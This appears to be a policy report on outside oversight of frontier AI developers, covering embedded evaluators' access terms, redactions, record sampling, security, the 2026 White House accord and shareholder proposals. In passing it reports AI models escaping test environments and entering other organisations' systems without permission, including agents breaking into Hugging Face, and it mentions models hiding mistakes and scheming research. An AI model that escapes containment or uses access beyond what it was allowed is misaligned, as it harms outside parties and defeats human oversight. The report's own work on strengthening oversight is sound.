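| Choice of questions | Broad: risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models could secretly work against their developer | METR sets priorities within one large training run; Transluce reviews alignment tests; Goodfire studies training runs |
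| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Code, data, models and training results relevant to the agreed claims | Selected models and records for each task |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Only staff OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Transluce can speak to approved researchers; unclear for the others |
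| Internal messages | No separate rule reported | No access to Slack, OpenAI's messaging system | No access to Slack |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | After redaction; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
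| Right to contest redactions | METR can question them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | None reported |
| What employees say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally |

Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR under Anthropic's terms. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists them as reasons for redaction. If the earlier version is right, METR can see this information and use it to reach conclusions, even if it can't publish it.

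### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers think not. Von Arx asks people to imagine being an "employee" who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

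The evaluations also cover a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. thezvi, who welcomes the programme as a start, notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

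OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. The lack of standards is a fair reason for caution, but Anthropic had offered broader terms a month earlier. Still, OpenAI's programme has strengths. Apollo can examine training data, reward records and intermediate versions of models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had told outside evaluators more than the basics about its training data. Anthropic's best terms apply to only one evaluator. Another, SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, which puts it in a weaker position than Apollo at OpenAI. Anyone judging a developer should look at its terms for all evaluators, not just the most favoured one.

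### What employees tell overseers

Employees can point an overseer to problems it wouldn't have thought to look for, but only if they can speak freely. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would probably stay silent. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR, which is better, but staff also need the same written protection as people who report to an oversight body.

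Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR a simple attestation that METR's findings about GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Attestations have some value because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and because a company takes a bigger risk when it signs a false statement than when one of its engineers misspeaks.

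But the rule gives OpenAI the greatest control over the most embarrassing information. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting where nobody took notes. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but apparently can't publish the allegation. Asking OpenAI to confirm the account might also reveal who talked to Apollo.

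A better rule would give the company ten working days to confirm or deny a statement. After that, the evaluator could publish it as an unconfirmed account, with the company's response. The evaluator should combine several questions in each request so that no question points to one person. Serious allegations can go straight to the oversight body.

### Redactions and omissions

Developers once had almost complete control over what the public learned from outside tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside assessors' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". Letting evaluators write their own reports is a large improvement, and the right to contest redactions protects it.

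Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and the evidence is a few lines of code. OpenAI could remove the code as a trade secret but would have to leave the conclusion. Apollo could then tell readers that it had seen strong evidence they could not check. In the summer pilot, the evaluators could not have mentioned the missing code, so readers might have thought the conclusion had little evidence to support it.

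Even with a right to object, when METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, the public can't tell who is correct because it can't see the text. The chair of the oversight body or a retired judge could read the original and publish a one-line ruling. A developer acting in good faith would lose little by agreeing to this, since the ruling wouldn't reveal the redacted text.

Companies can also leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. An evaluator's mandate should therefore cover omissions as well as redactions.

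METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on private evidence, which helps readers see how much they are taking on trust. An evaluator can also refuse to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. Contracts should protect the evaluator's right to refuse and to publish its reasons, because a developer may prefer a vague approval to an open refusal.

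### The first results, and other developers

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the new terms began. The first, published on 20 October, covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. The second, published on 5 November, covers the risks of automating AI research. The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced the terms, so METR probably did most of the work on it under older arrangements.

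A review of a company's report mainly tests the case the company chose to make. An evaluator that starts with its own questions can also find risks the company left out. METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is closer to that kind of work. None of OpenAI's four evaluators appears to have published results under the November agreements yet. When they do, it will be useful to check whether the reports include anything OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

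No other developer seems to have published comparable terms for evaluators inside the company. Elon Musk's xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download those models and study their internal workings without permission, but outsiders still can't see the companies' training records or documents, or question their staff.

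### How much overseers need to read

Six people can't read everything a large developer writes. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Global Security Mag, warns that evaluators with the same access as employees also face the same volume of documents. He calls METR's team at Anthropic a pilot and thinks the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

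A small team can still find widespread problems by reading a random sample of a company's records. Suppose 20 records reveal a problem, and overseers read a random 10% of all the records. They have a 90% chance of missing any given one of the 20, so their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. That chance falls to 41% if only five records reveal the problem, and to 10% if only one does. Random reading will therefore usually miss a single damning memo, which is another reason to protect employees who offer tips.

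The 88% no longer holds if the company chooses which files to open. Suppose it opens half its files, and only two of the 20 records are in that half. The overseers read the same number of records as before, which is now a fifth of those available to them. Their chance of seeing at least one of the two is 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%. If the open half contains none of the 20, the chance is zero. The company could leave out records without meaning to hide them, because staff might think a folder was irrelevant. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers received fuller records only after they noticed gaps.

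Sampling whole folders can also reduce the chance of finding the problem. If all 20 records are in one project's folder and the overseers choose a tenth of the folders, that chance drops to 10%. Readers can also miss the significance of what they read. If they overlook half of the revealing records they read, the original 88% becomes 64%. AI agents can read far more than people can, but the Hugging Face investigators found them less reliable, so people should re-read a random part of whatever the agents mark as harmless.

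The developer should give overseers an index of all its relevant records, including those it wants to withhold, so that they can draw the sample themselves. A senior executive should sign a statement that the index is complete. The overseers should publish how many of the sampled records the developer withheld.

### Trade secrets, security and leaks

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. A version without safety training could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work at several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

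*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. Evaluators could expose information by accident, have their passwords stolen, or keep their access after the work ends. The paper matches each risk to particular kinds of access. This is more useful than treating all access as equally dangerous, since reading an incident report, for example, doesn't give anyone a chance to steal the model. Google supported the research, which drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security experts.

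Evaluators are also attractive targets, because a small organisation may hold the secrets of several large ones. METR set an example by disclosing two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Many precautions interfere very little with oversight. Evaluators can work with a model through an interface that keeps its weights on the developer's servers, and their accounts can expire automatically. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the people testing a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

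Other precautions can hinder oversight. An escort protects documents, but staff won't speak freely if the escort can hear them, so interviews should be private. A log of every file an evaluator opens would help trace a leak, but it would also show executives what the evaluator was investigating. The security team could keep the log sealed and open it only if a leak is suspected and the oversight body consents.

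Confidentiality rules also affect what the public can conclude when an evaluator says nothing. METR tells its staff not to use private information when commenting on developers, except in official publications. The rule is sensible, and developers would be unlikely to give METR access without it. But it means METR's silence about a company is not a sign that all is well there. An evaluator could reduce the confusion by regularly publishing a list of the developers it is working with, what each assessment covers and the date by which it expects to report.

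## Voluntary commitments as a route to adoption

METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo inside OpenAI, because the companies agreed to let them in. No US federal law required this. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. Anyone who wants other developers to accept similar oversight needs to know why a company would limit its own freedom by making such a promise, and how well companies have kept the ones they made.

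### Why a developer might bind itself

After an accident, a developer has to convince people that it is back in control, but they trust its word less than before. Several developers were in this position in summer 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which models also got beyond their test environments. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promises outside checks on their safety controls. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people "more confidence" that the technology will work as intended.

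A developer may also make a promise because a rival has, as Altman did after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. But it is easier to announce a similar promise than to commit to the same terms.

Another motive is to head off stricter rules. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on government testing of new models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks played a key role in persuading him not to. The order Trump signed in June asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing, but they can decline. It also cut the government's maximum review period before release from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026). Zuckerberg drafted the September accord four months after the May lobbying. He may sincerely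 prefer company-run checks to government ones, but an industry that can point to its own controls also has a better argument against new laws.

Commitments can also help developers hire staff and win customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Many software companies already pay for outside security audits because large customers ask to see the report, and banks or hospitals could ask AI developers for similar reports.

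A company gets much of the benefit of a promise on the day it makes it, but most of the burden of keeping it comes later, when fewer people are watching.

### The cost of moving first

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for the same customers. Accepting oversight costs a company $1 billion a year in staff time and delayed releases. If only one company accepts, it also loses $3 billion in sales to the other. But each company that accepts makes a disaster less likely. A disaster would bring restrictions on both companies, so each acceptance is worth $2 billion to A and $2 billion to B. The table shows each company's yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars, relative to neither accepting, with A's listed first.

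| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B accepts, A gets 5 by refusing and only 3 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and loses 2 by accepting. A therefore does better by refusing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both refuse and get nothing, although they would get 3 each if both accepted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

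A joint commitment lets each company promise to accept oversight if the other does, so neither has to go first. But a company that quietly stops while its rival continues still gains $2 billion. A penalty of more than $2 billion, such as a fine or a loss of customers and staff, would remove that temptation, provided someone is likely to notice the breach. With a penalty of $3 billion, the chance of detection would have to be above two-thirds. At an even chance, a company that breaks its promise can expect to lose only $1.5 billion, so cheating is still profitable.

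Companies that expect to compete for years have a further reason to keep their promises. A company that breaks its promise gets 5 in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, both get 0 from then on. If both keep their promises, each gets 3 every year and has 6 by the end of the second. This reason also depends on the rival finding out about a broken promise.

If customers cared enough about outside checks that a company that accepted them alone lost less than $1 billion in sales, accepting would be the better choice whatever the other company did. The loss was probably smaller than usual after the summer's incidents, which may help explain why Anthropic announced its terms for METR a month before OpenAI signed its own agreements. However, a real market has more than two developers, and any company outside a joint commitment can take sales from those inside it.

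### The White House accord

*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg drafted and circulated a text, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

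The one-page accord sets out four layers of control but gives no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) sets these out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum standards must be |
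| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December | How far the team is protected from management |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | Criteria for the audit, and when it must finish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January | What makes a director independent |

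The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law "may make sense" over time, and it commits the companies to take them with or without a law.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters most because both train their own large models. They also sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the accord covers some of the models their customers use.

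### What the accord leaves out

The largest gap is the lack of common criteria. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met one that was far too low.

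The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies must hire auditors by 31 December but don't need minimum standards for their controls until 31 January. An auditor could sensibly spend January learning how the company works, but one that helped write the standards would later be checking its own work. Any conclusion an auditor reached before the standards existed would have little basis.

The accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Companies have to announce a plan for their controls, but the auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may never learn whether the controls worked. The accord also includes no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. In terms of the payoff table, both the chance of detection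 and the loss from being caught are low.

"Independent" could mean very little as well. If the companies borrow Nasdaq's definition, directors with large shareholdings could fill the board committee.

Commentators disagree about how much the accord is worth. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says other questions remain unanswered. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

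Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, or had promised to. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* goes further, arguing that every signatory already runs all four layers and so gave up nothing. That is an overstatement, because most developers scored poorly for board oversight of AI risk in 2025, and a working committee would be a real change for most signatories. The paper is more persuasive when it warns that, if Congress later copies the accord into law, the companies will have written rules that smaller competitors must pay to meet. Legislators could address this by applying the rules only above a certain revenue or model size.

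Setting standards together also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of developers that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development. An agreement on how to audit a model restricts competition much less than an agreement to delay one, so joint work on audit criteria is probably the safer place to begin.

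The signatories could close most of these gaps without waiting for the government. Each could name its auditor, publish the criteria and commit to a date for a public summary. Each could also deposit a sum that it would lose if a neutral panel found a serious breach. This would be a weaker version of the shared liability that gives nuclear operators a reason to care about one another's safety. The deposit would have to exceed what a company could gain by cheating.

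### The White House commitments of 2023

Developers had made similar commitments before the accord. In July 2023 seven of them, including Microsoft and Amazon, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, which included testing models with outside help, protecting their weights and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as steps that companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation.

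In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for a question if it had published enough to show that it had done what the question described.

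The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only about five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Microsoft and Amazon were among them, even though they refused to sign in 2026.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores are hard to interpret because a company might have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and some of the 11 did little model development and had few weights to protect. A zero on any commitment means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have kept a promise without saying so, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

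A high score also does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies would have done the same things anyway. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have argued that the commitments did not apply to it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, fit each company's role, and be verifiable by the public. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing. For the September accord, that would mean reports by the end of March 2027, but nobody has asked for them. The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should do the checking, and it has had dates since December, but it is hardly any better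 on public verification.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a stronger promise. Twenty have now signed, including three from China. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to explain how they would do this in safety frameworks published before the next summit, in February 2025.

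By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published nothing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai, were among the eight. Publishing a document is among the easiest promises to keep and to check, so 60% compliance nine months after the deadline is poor.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 frameworks that were published against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

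SaferAI's scores measure whether companies' promises were good enough by the standards of much older industries, whereas Wang and colleagues' 53% measures whether companies had done what they promised. SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They judged documents rather than conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework requires.

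Still, the details of the frameworks cast doubt on the promise to stop. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody could measure. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. A company with such a framework could release almost any model without clearly breaking its commitments.

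SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The gap was widest in risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, where the best combined score was 75% and the median 20%. Risk governance is a good subject for the next joint commitment because companies can improve it without any scientific breakthrough. Other industries and some of their rivals have already worked out how.

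### When developers revise their promises

Developers have also changed their frameworks after publishing them. In the best-known case, Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

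The payoff table partly supports Anthropic's defence that unilateral promises make little sense while competitors race ahead, because a company that accepts limits alone does worse than one that doesn't. Developers can also argue that the science moves quickly, so a threshold written in 2023 may prove to measure the wrong thing, and a company that could never revise it would have to keep using a useless test. SaferAI's researchers concede that flexible wording may be practical when so much is uncertain.

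These are arguments for a conditional promise, and Anthropic's pledge already had conditions. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that contained the pledge, allowed the company to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer moved ahead without equivalent ones. Footnotes are easy to overlook, so a developer should state conditions as prominently as the promise itself. The defence is weaker for promises such as publishing test results or letting an auditor in, which a developer can keep with little competitive disadvantage even if its rivals do nothing.

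Conditional promises can also erode safeguards if two developers may each relax theirs whenever the other does. A small reduction by one can then lead to a larger reduction by the other, until neither has much left. SaferAI raises a similar concern about frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Each framework therefore needs minimum safeguards that apply regardless of what competitors do.

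A developer could make revisions to its commitments more credible by stating in advance what would justify one. It could publish each change with its reasons and the old text beside the new, give 30 days' notice before weakening anything, and ask an outside overseer to confirm any claim that a rival has moved ahead without safeguards. SaferAI argues that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

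### Outside scorecards

A joint commitment without fines depends on broken promises coming to light, and scorecards make that more likely. Besides the two studies, the best-known scorecards are AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index used 33 indicators in six areas, and no company scored above a C+ in 2025. Investors, business customers and legislators can use the results without reading every framework themselves. A scorecard can also disprove the claim that a measure is impractical, by showing that a competitor has already adopted it.

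Scorecards rely mostly on what companies publish, so a developer can raise its score by writing a better policy, even if it doesn't follow the policy. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping the 2023 commitments, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in 2026. A scorecard is more useful if it gives most of its points for facts that someone outside the company has confirmed, such as the date of the last audit and the number of serious findings still open.

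The accord would be an easy subject for the next one. Six companies have five deadlines each, so the whole record would fit in a table with 30 boxes. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline. The report could include that table, with the name of each company's auditor. If it doesn't, journalists or researchers could ask the six companies for the information and publish the answers, including any refusals.

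## Shareholder pressure as a route to adoption

The September accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Shareholders can impose some penalties, but most of these embarrass a company without forcing it to act.

### Private talks

Any shareholder can write to a company, but executives mostly make time for investors who own a lot of shares or have a proposal ready to file. The investor often withdraws the proposal in return for a new policy or report, though the company is free to refuse the deal.

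CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) describes one such bargain. Microsoft promised Paul Chesser, of the conservative National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), that it would keep its existing thresholds for another year for submitting proposals, even if the SEC changes its rules. The NLPC also sponsors many of the proposals about AI.

Large funds have more influence, but using it has become riskier. SEC staff said in February 2025 that a fund with more than 5% of a company's shares may have to file much fuller disclosures if it makes its support for directors conditional on a policy change. A fund manager can still tell Alphabet, Google's parent company, that it would like the company to have outside evaluators. Private talks also leave no public record, so nobody else can check whether the company did what it agreed to do.

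### Shareholder proposals

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can put a proposal on the company's ballot after owning at least $25,000 of its shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83 would need 302 of them to qualify after one year and could file from November 2027.

Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote, though it rarely does. In 2021, Microsoft shareholders approved a proposal that led to a report on the company's sexual harassment policies, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

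No AI proposal in the table below came close to that. The vote figures come mainly from Microsoft (2024), Microsoft (2025), Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and the database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network.

| Company and year | Sponsor and request | Votes in favour | Board's reply or later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | Trillium, an asset manager: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 7.40% | Another investor made a similar request in 2026 |
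| Alphabet 2024 | Open MIC and others: yearly report on AI misinformation | 17.61% | A similar proposal won 9.26% in 2026; the board said its AI Principles already reduced the risk |
| Amazon 2024 | AFL-CIO, the US union federation: new committee of independent directors on AI and human rights | Rejected | The AFL-CIO asked for an outside assessment the next year |
| Apple 2024 | AFL-CIO: report on ethical guidelines for AI | 37.5% | The board said a report could reveal its plans to competitors |
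| Microsoft 2024 | Arjuna Capital: report on AI misinformation | 18.67% | The board cited existing safeguards |
| Microsoft 2024 | NLPC: report on the sources of AI training data | 36.19% | A proposal on AI data use won 13.36% in 2025 |
| Amazon 2025 | AFL-CIO: independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 10.27% | In 2026 a request for a worker-oriented AI council won almost no votes |
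| Apple 2025 | NLPC: report on AI training data | 11.57% | Apple had said it would not train on private data without permission |
| Microsoft 2025 | About 60 investors: assess whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.34% | A similar proposal goes to a vote on 8 December 2026 |
| Alphabet 2026 | A Canadian church pension plan: write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | The board cited its expertise and a new Risk and Compliance Committee |
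| Alphabet and Meta 2026 | NLPC: report on AI training data | 12.21% and 10.2% | Alphabet said its existing data rules were enough |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta 2026 | Trillium and others: explain how climate goals fit with AI's energy use | 7.4%, 18.4% and 6.9% | All three said they already disclosed enough |

None of these sponsors asked a company to let outsiders test its models for catastrophic risks. The AFL-CIO's 2025 proposal at Amazon came closest to outside oversight, but its assessors would have examined the board rather than the models.

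It is hard to trace any change to the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) suggests that the request to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter prompted Alphabet to create its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. But in the statement in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the sponsor complains that Alphabet removed human rights from both committees' charters that month, so the sponsor wrote it after the new committee existed. A lawsuit better explains why Alphabet created the committee.

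Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some services in September 2025, three months before the vote on human rights. GeekWire attributes that decision to evidence supporting a Guardian report. Microsoft published a summary of its review in June 2026. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting this year's proposal, Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects that the summary doesn't explain the review's methods or specific findings.

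Support for AI proposals is also falling. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. But average support for all shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

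### What founder control hides

Founders' votes make outside support look smaller than it is. If insiders cast 51% of the votes and all oppose a proposal, total support of 18% means that about 37% (18/49) of outside votes were in favour. Whenever all insiders vote against a proposal, outside support is total support divided by the outsiders' share of the votes cast.

In Alphabet's 2026 vote on AI training data, 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or 12.21%, were in favour. Insiders hold nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and 8.36 billion votes in total. If those shares all voted against the proposal, they made up 67.56% of the votes cast. Outside shareholders would then have cast the remaining 32.44%, and their support would have been 37.6% (12.21/32.44).

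The estimate of outside support would be only 29.7% if it used the Class B shares' 58.9% of all existing votes, because many outside shareholders didn't vote. The 37.6% estimate is a maximum, since outside support was lower if some Class B holders didn't vote at the meeting or supported the proposal.

In 2024 the gap between the total vote and the independent vote was large enough to hide majority support at Meta. Open MIC calculates in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) that its proposal on AI misinformation won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. As the sponsor, Open MIC had a reason to choose a flattering method, but the arithmetic is plausible. Outside support for the similar proposal at Alphabet in 2026 was at most 28.6%, so founder control can't explain the whole decline. Support also fell steeply at Microsoft, which has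 no controlling founder.

Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal that has gone to a vote twice in five years and won less than 15% the second time. The proposal on AI training data won 12.31% at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027 even though up to 37.6% of outside votes supported it. A fairer rule would count only outside votes, which would require companies to publish results by class of share. Anthropic could publish results by class from its first annual meeting, since its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most proposals.

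### The rules on proposals may disappear

Companies used to ask SEC staff before they left a shareholder proposal off the ballot. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, four of which still reached a vote, and seven in 2026, none of which reached a vote. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

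In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and has held back the development of state law. Without the rule, shareholders' rights to make proposals would depend on state law and each company's own rules. The SEC also proposed to let management vote other shareholders' shares on a proposal left off its ballot, unless those shareholders ticked a box to prevent it.

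In *Lobby Day*, a campaigner's case against the change, McRitchie (2026) points out that boards can often rewrite bylaws without a shareholder vote. He objects that the SEC estimated savings of about $39.6 million a year but did not estimate the value of the benefits of proposals. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price. This evidence concerns profits rather than safety, but it weakens the claim that proposals only waste money.

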